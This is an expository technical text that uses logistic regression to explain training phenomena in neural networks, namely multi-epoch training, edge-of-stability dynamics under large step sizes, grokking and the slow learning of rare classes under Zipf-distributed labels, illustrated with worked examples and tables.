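Double descent and benign overfitting both concern models that can fit their training set, but large language models have mostly seen each piece of text only once or a few times. In a single pass, every example is new to the model, so the loss on that example just before the update is an unbiased estimate of the test loss. A wrong label moves the weights once, and later examples partly undo the change. Mallinar and colleagues compared one-pass training with training to a full fit on handwritten digits. After one pass, a network was benign in their sense, meaning that the harm from wrong labels vanished as the training set grew. The same architecture was tempered when they trained it until it fitted every label.

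Repeated data matter more as developers run short of new text, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls the need for a theory of training over several epochs (passes through the data) urgent. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) trained language models of different sizes repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Larger models generally reached a lower loss on held-out text, and the best number of epochs fell from 21 for the smallest models to 6 for the largest. Someone who trained every model for 21 epochs would therefore train the large ones for much too long, and might wrongly conclude that their size made them worse.

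Averaging the predictions of separately trained models also helped. These ensembles did better than larger single models and could train for longer before their performance declined. This would be expected if much of the late decline in performance comes from variance, since averaging cancels errors that differ between models. Logistic regression has no direct counterpart, because runs from different starting weights on the same data converge to the same classifier. Ensembles of logistic regressions help only if their members are trained on different examples or features.

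*High-Dimensional Statistics* calls it an open question whether a language model could fit its training text completely and still predict well. The theorems about max-margin classifiers give little reason for optimism, because they are about how often the predicted label is wrong, and language models have to predict probabilities. In the example with 100,000 features, the classifier is wrong on only 0.7% of new inputs, but its test loss goes to infinity as its weights grow.

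## Training with large step sizes

Most of the results so far about where gradient descent ends up assume steps small enough that the training loss falls at every step. Engineers usually train neural networks with larger steps, and the loss goes up and down on its way to a low value. The loss in logistic regression can also oscillate, but on separable data it settles after a while because the loss surface flattens as the predictions become more confident. A network's loss surface tends to become more curved during training, so the instability can last much longer.

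### The classical limit

The loss ½ax² has curvature a everywhere. Its gradient is ax, so a gradient descent step of size η changes x to (1 − ηa)x. x shrinks towards the minimum at zero if a is below 2/η, because the factor 1 − ηa then lies between −1 and 1, but if a is above 2/η, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. A quadratic loss with many weights splits into independent problems of this kind, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian. Gradient descent is therefore stable only if the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is below 2/η.

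*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the stability limit on curvature, 2/η, with curvatures of 20 and 1. At a step size of η = 0.09, the limit is 22.2 and each step multiplies the errors in the two directions by −0.8 and 0.91, so both shrink. At η = 0.11, the limit is 18.2 and each step multiplies the error in the first direction by −1.2. After 20 steps that error is 38 times as large, although the other direction still converges.

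For other losses, the rule applies to the quadratic approximation at the current weights. The usual advice is to choose η below 2/sharpness everywhere, which guarantees that the loss never rises.

### Networks at the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full gradient descent and measured the sharpness during training. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it almost always rose, which they call progressive sharpening. In a small network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, it rose to 2/η = 200. The weights then began to oscillate with growing amplitude along the most curved direction, just as on a quadratic. After about 215 steps the loss spiked, but training didn't diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling unevenly. They named this regime the edge of stability and also found it in convolutional networks and a small transformer.

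The threshold seems to hold the sharpness down. When η was cut from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of training, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new threshold. Adding momentum changes the threshold for a quadratic, and the sharpness of networks trained with momentum levelled off at the changed value.

Staying below the limit can be very slow. In VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when Cohen and colleagues approximated training with infinitely small steps. A stable step size would have to be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at η = 0.16.

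Simon and colleagues list the edge of stability among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, but the precise version holds only for full-batch gradient descent. With mini-batches, larger steps still lead to lower sharpness, but the sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value. Sharpness also rises much less in shallow or very wide networks and in networks trained on easy data.

### The same oscillation in a convex model

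Logistic regression can oscillate with only two weights and two training examples. Let the examples be yx = (0.2, 0.9) and yx = (0.2, −0.5), and let the loss be the average over both. Both examples push w₁ up but push w₂ in opposite directions. At w = 0 the sharpness is 0.133, so the classical limit on the step size is 15. The table compares step sizes of 40 and 4.

| Step | w₁ (η = 40) | w₂ (η = 40) | Loss (η = 40) | Loss (η = 4) |
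|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 7.1 | −3.5 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 1.78 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 14.6 | 1.6 | 0.064 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 15.0 | 0.8 | 0.047 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 15.4 | 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.48 |

With the large step size, w₂ oscillates because each update that corrects one example makes the other worse. Meanwhile, w₁ grows at every step. After four steps, w₁ is large enough to outweigh the examples' disagreement over w₂, so both are classified correctly and the loss drops sharply.

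These early steps resemble Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron algorithm. Tyurin (2026), in *Gradient Descent as a Perceptron Algorithm*, recounts that as η goes to infinity, the weights divided by η follow a batch version of the perceptron. After the first step, each update in this version adds up the misclassified examples and ignores the rest. Classical arguments show that it finds a separating classifier after finitely many steps if one exists.

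Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that gradient descent on separable data converges for every constant step size, under a mild condition on the support vectors. The loss eventually falls at a rate of 1/t or faster, and the direction of the weights still tends to the max-margin classifier. This depends on the slope of the logistic loss being at most 1 however wrong a prediction is, so that a bad step can't trigger an arbitrarily large correction. The exponential loss exp(−y w·x) has the same tail for correct predictions, but its corrections grow with the mistake. Wu, Braverman and Lee give a dataset of two examples on which, with a large step size, the exponential loss goes to infinity and one weight changes sign at every step.

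A year later, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) showed in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* that large steps also make training faster. For large η, the unstable phase lasts at most a number of steps proportional to η, and t steps after it ends, the loss is of order 1/(ηt), up to logarithmic factors. In a run of T steps, one can therefore choose η proportional to T so that the unstable phase takes at most half of the steps and the final loss is of order 1/T². The researchers also constructed a dataset on which the loss is at least of order 1/T if it never rises. However, when η is proportional to T, the proof no longer guarantees a solution with a good margin.

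### How long the unstable phase lasts

Crawshaw and Liu trained on 256 MNIST images and found that the unstable phase did not get longer as they raised η exponentially, even though a bound proportional to η suggests that it would. For data with two features, they proved a bound that doesn't depend on η once η is large enough. Up to a logarithmic factor, this bound is n/γ + 1/γ², where γ is the margin.

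The low-loss region is a wedge that widens along the max-margin direction. Gradient descent can keep missing this region only by jumping across it, and the jumps must get longer as the weights move further along that direction. A long jump requires a large gradient, which also moves the weights further along the max-margin direction. The weights' component in that direction therefore grows exponentially with the number of jumps, and the oscillation soon ends.

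Crawshaw and Liu conjectured that the length of the phase is independent of η for any number of features. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, disproved this. For a fixed number of examples and a small enough margin, the worst case grows like

(ln η)^(min(n, p) − 2)

With three examples and three features, raising the step size η from a thousand to a million roughly doubles the worst-case delay, whereas the 2024 bound would allow it to grow a thousandfold. The delay arises because an example that hardly affects the current step can become important again later. The loss can keep oscillating after every example is classified correctly.

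The formula is less reassuring in the high-dimensional regime, because the exponent is 998 with 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, and the theorem keeps n fixed while η grows. But the formula describes the worst dataset, and the MNIST experiment suggests that ordinary data behave much better.

### Why logistic regression settles and networks sharpen

For a single example with yx = 1, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−w)) and its curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of the correct label. At w = 0 the curvature is 0.25, so the classical step size limit, 2/sharpness, is 8. At w = 5 the curvature is about 0.0066 and the limit is about 300. A step size of 100 is therefore far above the limit at w = 0 but well below it at w = 5.

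Low curvature at the current weights doesn't guarantee a safe step, because P(1 − P) is close to zero for confident mistakes as well as confident correct predictions. After the first large step in the table, the sharpness is 0.029, below 2/η = 0.05, yet the next step raises the loss. A loss below 2/η is a better guarantee. If no input is longer than 1, the sharpness and the length of the gradient are both at most the average loss, so below this threshold the curvature is low and the next step is short. The loss then never rises again, a fact that Wen and colleagues use. In the table, the loss falls below 2/η at step 5.

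The Hessian of logistic regression is the average of P(1 − P) x xᵀ. The inputs x are fixed and P(1 − P) is at most 0.25, its value at w = 0, so the sharpness is never higher than at w = 0. It can fall and recover during the oscillations, but it can't rise steadily from there as it does in networks.

In a network, the Hessian is approximately the average of P(1 − P) g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to all the weights. Unlike x, g changes during training. Cohen and colleagues separated the two factors in a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes from cars. The largest eigenvalue of the average of g gᵀ rose throughout training. The sharpness rose with it at first, then dropped near the end, when most predictions were confident and P(1 − P) was small.

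The late drop is good evidence for a shared mechanism, since the same factor causes the flattening in both models. Progressive sharpening comes from g, which logistic regression holds fixed. The sharpening weakens as networks get wider and, under a suitable scaling of the weights, vanishes in the infinite-width limit, where training no longer changes the features. The 2024 theorem extends to two-layer networks close to this limit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is inconclusive about progressive sharpening.

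### When the best weights are finite

The curvature of the logistic loss can keep falling toward zero during training only if the weights can grow without limit. Suppose every input is x = 1 and three quarters of the labels are +1. The loss is then minimized at a weight of ln 3, where the predicted probability of +1 is P = 0.75 and the curvature is 0.1875. If the step size η is above 2/0.1875 ≈ 10.7, gradient descent near this minimum moves away from it, and training for longer does not change this.

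The minimum is stable when the step size η is below 2/sharpness, measured at the minimum, but gradient descent may still not reach it. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and Cao, 2024) shows that with one feature, gradient descent converges from any starting point if η is below half this limit. For every step size between half the limit and the limit, there is a dataset on which it instead falls into a stable cycle, repeating the same few weight values forever. With more features, this can happen even below half the limit.

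These datasets are somewhat artificial. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) points out that the cycles rely on a few very large inputs, outliers that contribute to the gradient at only some points on the cycle. It asks whether convergence up to the full limit returns if all inputs have the same length.

Ridge regularization also makes the best weights finite, even on separable data. Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025), in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, find that, under some further assumptions on the data, gradient descent then diverges from almost every starting point once the step size η is well above 1/(λ ln(1/λ)), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Moderately large steps still help. For λ below about 1/n², they reduce the number needed from order 1/λ to order 1/√λ, matching Nesterov's momentum, a standard way to accelerate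 gradient descent.

### Speed without instability

Gradient descent can converge quickly on separable data without oscillating. In *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression*, Kale, Marion and colleagues (2026) start with a small step size and increase it on a schedule fixed in advance. Let S be the squared margin times the sum of all step sizes so far. Once S is large, the next step size is S/(2 ln² S). The loss never rises, because the step sizes grow no faster than the loss surface flattens.

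The title slightly overstates the result. With this schedule, S grows roughly like exp(c t^(1/3)) for some constant c, which is faster than any power of t but slower than an exponential. The resulting rate is still much faster than 1/T². The schedule requires knowing the margin, but not how long training will last. So logistic regression trains quickly because large steps become safe, and the unstable phase is a drawback of using them from the start.

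This remedy doesn't transfer easily to networks, where sharpening makes the safe step smaller over time. Cohen and colleagues tried setting η to 1/sharpness at every step, which ensured that the loss always fell. A fixed step size of 1/sharpness, measured once at the start, often raised the loss but trained much faster, which suggests that tolerating some instability helps networks train quickly.

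### Flat solutions that generalize badly

Large steps might also improve predictions. In one of the 2023 experiments, Wu and colleagues trained a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images, and a step size of 0.1 gave better test accuracy than 0.01. A popular explanation is that large steps rule out sharp solutions and that flat ones generalize better.

The logistic loss makes this explanation doubtful. Scaling up the weights of any separating classifier leaves its test error unchanged, but its sharpness falls towards zero as its confidence grows. A classifier that has memorized wrong labels can therefore be arbitrarily flat.

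*Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (Qiao and Wang, 2025) proves a similar result for small networks with a single input feature. For n evenly spaced inputs with any labels, some network gives every training example a score of G in favour of its label and has a sharpness of at most order (n²G + 1)e^(−G). As G grows, this bound goes to zero, even if the labels are noisy and the network fits them all. This can't happen with the square loss, because every solution that fits noisy labels exactly is sharp.

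Qiao and Wang also show that flat networks do well between the leftmost and rightmost inputs on which their predictions remain uncertain, provided the networks already generalize to some extent. The proofs concern which flat solutions exist, and Qiao and Wang don't claim that gradient descent finds the bad ones. But flatness alone can't explain good generalization under the logistic loss, since it partly measures confidence.

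### The smallest networks

Researchers have looked for the simplest losses beyond logistic regression that reproduce the edge of stability. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analyzes one whose training ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. The loss has two weights and, up to scaling, the form (u²v² − 1)². Every point with uv = 1 is a minimum with sharpness 8(u² + v²), so some minima are much flatter than others. If η = 0.1, then 2/η is 20, and gradient descent can settle only at minima where u² + v² is below 2.5. When logistic regression on non-separable data has a unique minimum, gradient descent has no flatter one to move to, which helps explain why it may cycle instead.

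A second layer can speed up training even if it adds no new functions. Tyurin trained a linear classifier on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, and at the best step size it took about 330,000 steps to separate them. Adding a convolution with only two weights in front of the classifier cut this to about 20,000 steps, although the model still computed a linear function of the pixels. With very large starting weights, training this model also follows a kind of perceptron algorithm, and the largest step size the analysis allows doesn't depend on the weights' length. The sharpness can grow with the square of that length, so the 2/η rule would require far smaller steps than necessary.

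Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, follow a nonlinear network through the whole of training. The inputs are −1, 0 and 1, with labels +1, −1 and +1, so no linear classifier can separate them. The network has two ReLU units and three weights, w, b and c. Its score is

max(0, wx + b) + max(0, −wx + b) + c

As long as |w| is larger than |b| and b keeps its sign, training is exactly a logistic regression with parameters |w|, b and c. The two outer inputs both have the features (1, 1, 1). The middle input's features, multiplied by its label, are (0, 0, −1) if b is negative and (0, −2, −1) if b is positive. When b becomes positive, the squared length of the middle input's feature vector jumps from 1 to 5, and its contribution to the curvature can jump too.

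For suitable starting weights and step sizes, the sharpness provably rises past 2/η and training still succeeds. The loss falls like 5/(ηt), and the weights approach a max-margin direction, with the boundary halfway between the classes. With some very large step sizes, the loss spikes once and then becomes tiny within two to five updates, much like the collapse in the table.

However, an overshoot can also permanently stop both units from learning. If b falls to −|w| or below, they output zero on all three inputs, their gradients vanish, and the total loss can never drop below 1.91. This cannot happen in separable logistic regression. Nguyen and colleagues show that steps of up to a quarter of |w| avoid the problem once |w| is larger than |b|. But |w| grows only about as fast as ln t, so the loss falls like 1/(t ln t), which is only slightly faster than with a constant step.

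## Delayed generalization

In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early, does no better than chance on new data for a long time, and then learns to generalize. Logistic regression can show a similar delay when the number of features is slightly less than half the number of training examples.

### The original observation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer to fill in missing entries in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so it had to infer the table's structure from the training entries. With half the table as training data, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up.

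The delay was longest when the training set was barely large enough for the model to generalize. On a table of combined permutations, with 25–30% of the entries as training data, using 1% less of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training data and on held-out data rose almost together.

### The same delay in logistic regression

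Beck and colleagues start with two classes that differ in one feature, which equals μ in one class and −μ in the other. The other p features are Gaussian noise. Multiplying each input by its label gives every example the same label and the same value of the informative feature, and the noise stays Gaussian. After rescaling, the informative feature is always 1, so its weight acts as a bias b. The score is then

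S·x + b

where S is a vector of p weights and x is pure noise with standard deviation σ in each feature. The correct label is always +1. (The paper uses −1, which only flips the signs.) A large σ means that the noise is strong compared with the informative feature.

The correct rule is to answer +1 for every x. Accuracy on new inputs is Φ(b/(σ|S|)), where Φ is again the Gaussian probability function, so generalization becomes perfect only as b/|S| goes to infinity. This happens if and only if the training inputs are not separable from the origin, meaning that no S makes S·x positive for all of them. Flipping the sign of Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution, so Cover's count for random labels applies here, and the threshold is κ = 1/2.

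Above the threshold, some S fits the training data from noise alone. Let M be the margin of the best such S, that is, the largest value that S·x can reach on every training example if S has length 1. Gradient descent converges to the direction that minimizes |S|² + b² subject to S·x + b ≥ 1. For a given b below 1, the shortest suitable S has length (1 − b)/M, and minimizing over b gives b/|S| = 1/M. The limiting accuracy is therefore

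Φ(1/(σM)) = ½ [1 + erf(1/(σM√2))]

For large n and p, M = σm, where m solves κ = E[(m + Z)₊²] and Z is a standard Gaussian variable. With σ = 5, the final accuracy is 95% for κ = 0.52, 63% for κ = 0.6 and 55% for κ = 0.8.

Below the threshold, S stays finite. For large scores, the loss on one example is close to exp(−b) × exp(−S·x). The factor exp(−b) slows S down but doesn't change its path, so S moves toward the minimum of the average of exp(−S·x), which is at a finite S because the inputs are not separable from the origin. As S approaches this minimum, b grows like ln t and the test accuracy tends to 100%.

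### Why training lingers

Just below κ = 1/2, some S almost separates the training inputs. S stops growing only because it narrowly fails to separate them, so its final length tends to infinity as κ approaches 1/2 from below. A small b is enough to correct the training examples that S leaves slightly on the wrong side, but b must outgrow σ|S| for the model to be accurate on new inputs. Strong noise speeds up the growth of σS by a factor of σ² relative to b, so the model overfits before b has grown much.

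Beck and colleagues capture this in a model with only two training inputs, 1 and −δ in units of σ. The gap δ = 1 − 2κ stands for the distance from the threshold. With the exponential loss, σS heads for ln(1/δ)/(1 + δ). Suppose it gets there immediately, as it nearly does when σ is large, and let b start at zero. Both training examples are then correct before time 1, where time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The test accuracy reaches 95% much later:

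| δ | Final σS | b needed for 95% | Time to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 3,400 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 11.4 | 169,000 |

The full model behaved the same way in simulations with 40,000 examples, σ = 5 and a step size of 0.01. Of the three values of κ tested, only the one just below 1/2 produced a marked delay, and the test loss in that run did not fall steadily. In smaller runs with 400 examples, the time between training accuracy passing 90% and test accuracy doing so rose sharply near the threshold. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian, as long as it is symmetric around zero. If the informative feature is also noisy, the final accuracy falls short of 100%, but the delay remains.

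### Whether it is the same phenomenon

Under plain gradient descent, the logistic model's test accuracy rises from the start instead of staying at chance. This difference seems superficial, because it disappeared when Beck and colleagues used κ = 0.495 and Adam, the optimizer that Power and colleagues had used.

A more serious difference is that logistic regression does not learn new features. The informative feature is already in the input, and the model only has to give it enough weight. A network that learns modular arithmetic has to build its own features. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) traced this in a transformer that learned modular addition using trigonometric identities. The network memorized its training data in the first 1,400 epochs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it formed a circuit, a part of the network that carries out the general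 calculation, while the test loss stayed high. By epoch 14,000 it had lost the memorized solution. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, favoured the circuit because the circuit needed smaller weights than memorization did.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits the explanation based on competing circuits with two confirmed predictions, which Varma and colleagues made in 2023. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that already generalizes stops doing so when trained further on too little data. The other is "semi-grokking", in which accuracy rises late and stops at a middling level. But logistic regression predicts something similar without any circuits. If we remove training examples until κ is above 1/2, gradient descent eventually approaches the max-margin direction from any starting point, and the accuracy drops to Φ(1/(σM)). We therefore can't use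 these predictions to decide which explanation is right.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) tested feature learning more directly in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They propose that a network first fits its training data with almost fixed features ("lazy" training) and adapts them later ("rich" training). Their main example has the network learn a quadratic function of D inputs. Fixed features need on the order of D² examples to learn it, while a network that adapts its features needs far fewer. With an intermediate number of examples, the network can generalize only once its features have changed. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant, which slows feature learning, lengthened the delay before generalization, and a small constant removed the delay. The same adjustment eliminated grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition.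 Logistic regression can't reproduce this mechanism because its features never change.

### Rounding errors and growing scores

Some networks never grok unless they have weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trace this to limited numerical precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number below about 10⁻⁷ to 1 has no effect. Once the correct class's score exceeds every other score by about 16, the computed loss is therefore exactly zero, and the gradient that should raise the correct score disappears. They call this softmax collapse. In their modular addition runs without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began, and the collapse began later with 64-bit numbers. Replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly let the networks grok without weight decay.

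Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay in generalization to growing scores. After a network has fitted its data, most of the gradient scales up the weights, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. When they removed that part of the gradient, the networks generalized quickly, with no initial phase of overfitting.

Growing scores also slow down the logistic model. In the two-point example, the gradient of b equals the loss, which shrinks like exp(−b). If we divide every step by the current loss, b grows at a constant rate, and for δ = 0.001 the time to 95% accuracy falls from 169,000 to 11. Closeness to the threshold determines how far b has to go, but the vanishing gradient causes most of the delay. The delay also disappears in networks when the scores can't grow so freely, so this part of it plausibly has the same mechanism in both. But Kumar and colleagues observed grokking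 with the square loss, which penalizes scores that are too large, so this mechanism can't be the full explanation.

Prieto and colleagues also observed grokking without weight decay, while the weight norm was growing. That is a problem for theories in which regularization slowly moves the network from a solution with large weights to one with small weights. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) defends such a theory. It reports 15 runs on sparse parity, a task where the label depends on whether a few relevant inputs contain an even number of −1s. The memorizing solution had the smaller weights in these runs, and grokking was absent, as the theory predicted. But Prieto and colleagues did get grokking on sparse parity without regularization and with a growing weight norm, so a difference in norm is at most one cause among several.

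### Representation and readout

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) divide a network into the readout, which is its final linear layer, and the earlier layers, which produce the representation. They measured how well the representation separates the classes by projecting it at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions until the classes were no longer linearly separable. Roughly 20–80% of this measure's total improvement on training data, and 5–50% on test data, came before test accuracy rose sharply, which is evidence that feature learning had already begun. Before the rise, updates to the readout favoured the training examples.

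This is evidence against a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which the features first stay fixed and then suddenly change, but it fits a milder version in which they change slowly throughout. It also suggests that logistic regression can represent the readout's part in grokking. The readout is a softmax regression and can overfit for the reasons Beck and colleagues give, but their model has no counterpart to the slow improvement of the readout's inputs.

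### The conjecture about thresholds

Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally occurs near the interpolation threshold, or more broadly near a critical point where the memorizing and generalizing solutions swap stability. They don't claim that linear separability is always what matters. The breadth of the conjecture makes it hard to refute, since nearly every task has some amount of data below which a model can't learn it. A fair test would have to locate the threshold before measuring any delays. A long delay far from the threshold would then be evidence against the conjecture, but the absence of a delay near it would not, because even the logistic model also needs strong noise to show one.

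In Power and colleagues' experiments, the delay depends on data in a way that fits the conjecture. An experiment by Prieto and colleagues fits it too. They cut the inputs of a modular addition network from 226 to 28 by giving each number a random binary code. This made the training set harder to memorize, and training and test accuracy then rose together. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) gives some theoretical support. For linear regression with a sparse signal, it derives delayed generalization at the critical sample size for recovering the signal, provided the method favours sparse weights. With a ridge penalty and noisy labels, fitting the data exactly increases the error.

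Two other linear models are hard to reconcile with the conjecture. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, derive a delay for classes separated by a fixed margin, which are therefore not on the verge of becoming inseparable. If one class has many more support vectors than the other, the imbalance pushes the bias away from its best value. The bias stays bounded while the other weights grow like ln t, so the boundary shifts back into place extremely slowly. They also observed the predicted behaviour of the bias in a deep network trained on MNIST.

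Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, use the square loss, whose interpolation threshold is κ = 1. Their model has one weak informative feature of size ε, whose weight is a product of two trainable numbers, and many noise features. For any fixed κ below 1, and without weight decay, the delay is proportional to

1/(2(1 − κ)ε)

Halving the signal therefore doubles the delay at any distance from the threshold. At the threshold, generalization is delayed further because the model must still suppress the noise after it has mostly learned the informative feature.

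This refutes the claim that long delays occur only close to the threshold. In this model, however, nearly perfect training accuracy long before generalization still requires κ to be fairly close to 1. Before the informative feature has any influence, the noise features can fit a share of the training labels equal to Φ(√(κ/(1 − κ))). That share is 99.9% at κ = 0.9, the value in one of the paper's experiments, but only 84% at κ = 0.5.

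### Beyond small algorithmic datasets

*Omnigrok* (2022) reported grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and the training set-up non-standard. The digit experiment started from greatly enlarged weights and used only 1,000 training images. Chou and colleagues found that the representation got worse early in that run. The final accuracy was about 80%, and both the delay and the early decline in the representation disappeared under ordinary training. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed.

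Other work extends the term "grokking" to networks whose resistance to adversarial examples improves late in training. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) rejects that usage and lists softmax collapse among the problems that arise when training runs too long.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, claim to have found "local" grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared ten checkpoints and acknowledge that the model as a whole doesn't grok, but they report that groups of benchmark questions improve well after the loss on related training text has levelled off. However, they formed each group from questions that the model began to answer correctly at the same checkpoint, so every group shows a sudden jump at that checkpoint even if the model's overall improvement is smooth. They also count a text as memorized if its loss is low and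 stable, but in near single-pass training that loss can be low before the model has seen the text.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the pattern may not come from pretraining, and that they had no validation split. Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on web text and tested them on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which they separated by whether the crucial phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. For five of six eligible grammatical phenomena, the models reached 80% accuracy earlier on pairs whose crucial phrase was in the training text than on the other pairs.

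Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced such long lags, so exposure, or something correlated with it, affects the lag. But the random splits don't control for word frequency. Phrases that occur in a training text tend to contain more common words, which may be easier for a model early in training. The lag is also much milder than grokking in the original sense, since it occurred within the first 2,000 steps and the models had not fitted their training text.

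## Rare classes, optimizers and scaling laws

Language models learn common words sooner than rare ones, partly because common words supply more training examples. Logistic regression with thousands of classes also learns the common classes first, and in this simpler model one can calculate how long each class takes to learn and how those times shape the loss curve. The calculation helps explain why engineers train language models with Adam, or a newer optimizer called Muon, instead of plain gradient descent.

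### Next-word prediction as classification

The softmax regression in a language model's last layer can have more than 100,000 classes, one for each token, and some tokens are far more common than others. According to Zipf's law, the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words that followed this law exactly, the most common word would make up 9% of the text. The 49,000 words outside the top 1,000 would each occur less than once in 11,000 words, but together they would make up 34% of the text.

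*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes heavy-tailed imbalance from ordinary class imbalance. If 99% of patients are healthy, a model that predicts poorly for the sick ones still has a low average loss. But rare words together make up a large part of a language model's text, so a model that predicts them poorly does badly on much of its data.

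The last layer of a network most closely resembles logistic regression, because the inner layers learn their own features. In the simplest convex models, each class has its own typical input, so the input determines the class, whereas in text many different words can follow the same context. Input words are as unevenly distributed as output words, and Kunstner and colleagues suggest that this could separately slow the learning of embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network.

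### Learning one class after another

*SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers K classes, where class i has frequency πᵢ proportional to i^(−α). The class means are perpendicular vectors of length 1, so there must be at least as many features as classes. Each input is its class mean plus noise.

Suppose that there is no noise and that gradient descent takes tiny steps from zero weights. Let Pᵢ be the probability the model gives to the correct label on inputs from class i. It starts at 1/K and, for large K, follows the equation

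dPᵢ/dt = πᵢ Pᵢ (1 − Pᵢ)²

where t is the step size times the number of steps. While Pᵢ is small, it grows exponentially at rate πᵢ. It therefore takes a time of about (ln K)/πᵢ to get from 1/K to a sizeable value. No other class appears in the equation, so each class follows its own schedule, and the model learns them in order of frequency.

The table uses the exact formula with K = 2,048 classes. It shows when the model reaches a probability of 50% on a class and what share of the data belongs to even rarer classes.

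| Class | Time, α = 2 | Data in rarer classes, α = 2 | Time, α = 1 | Data in rarer classes, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 39% | 71 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,400 | 5.8% | 710 | 64% |
| 100 | 142,000 | 0.58% | 7,100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 14 million | 0.03% | 71,000 | 9% |

With α = 2, class 100 takes 10,000 times as long as class 1. An example from a class the model hasn't learned costs about ln K, so the total loss is roughly ln K times the share of data in such classes. By time t, training has reached rank (t/ln K)^(1/α). For α above 1, the share of data beyond rank r falls like r^(−(α−1)), which gives

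loss ≈ (ln K)^(2−1/α) × t^(−(1−1/α))

up to a constant factor. For α = 2 the exponent is 1/2, so halving the loss takes four times as long.

With α = 1, every tenfold increase in training time lowers the unlearned share by about 28 percentage points (last column), whereas under a power law the share would fall by a constant factor. Tsiolis and colleagues prove that no power law holds in this phase for any α up to 1. This complicates the comparison with language models, because α = 1 is Zipf's law. Once the model has learned nearly all the classes, the loss falls like K/t for every α, which is the usual 1/t rate for separable data.

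For α above 1 the curve is smooth. In the logistic model, the loss on class i is −ln Pᵢ. By the equation above, it falls at a steady rate of about πᵢ from the start, so there is no long plateau followed by a sudden drop. Comparable models of shallow networks, which learn a weighted sum of simple functions, show sudden drops early in training as they learn the largest components, and follow a power law only later.

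The theorem also covers noisy inputs, but only up to a time of order 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise. For that time to be long enough to reach class 100 in the α = 2 column, σ would have to be around 0.00001 or less. In simulations with noise, the loss followed the noiseless curve for a while and then fell more slowly, which the theory doesn't yet explain. Stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once behaves the same way as the idealized version if its steps are small enough.

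### The best use of a compute budget

To represent the size of a model, Tsiolis and colleagues keep only the m leading principal components of the inputs, which are essentially the means of the m most frequent classes. The model can't tell the remaining classes apart, so its probability for them stays near 1/K. After the initial plateau, the loss is of order

m^(−(α−1)) ln K + (ln K)^(2−1/α) t^(−(1−1/α))

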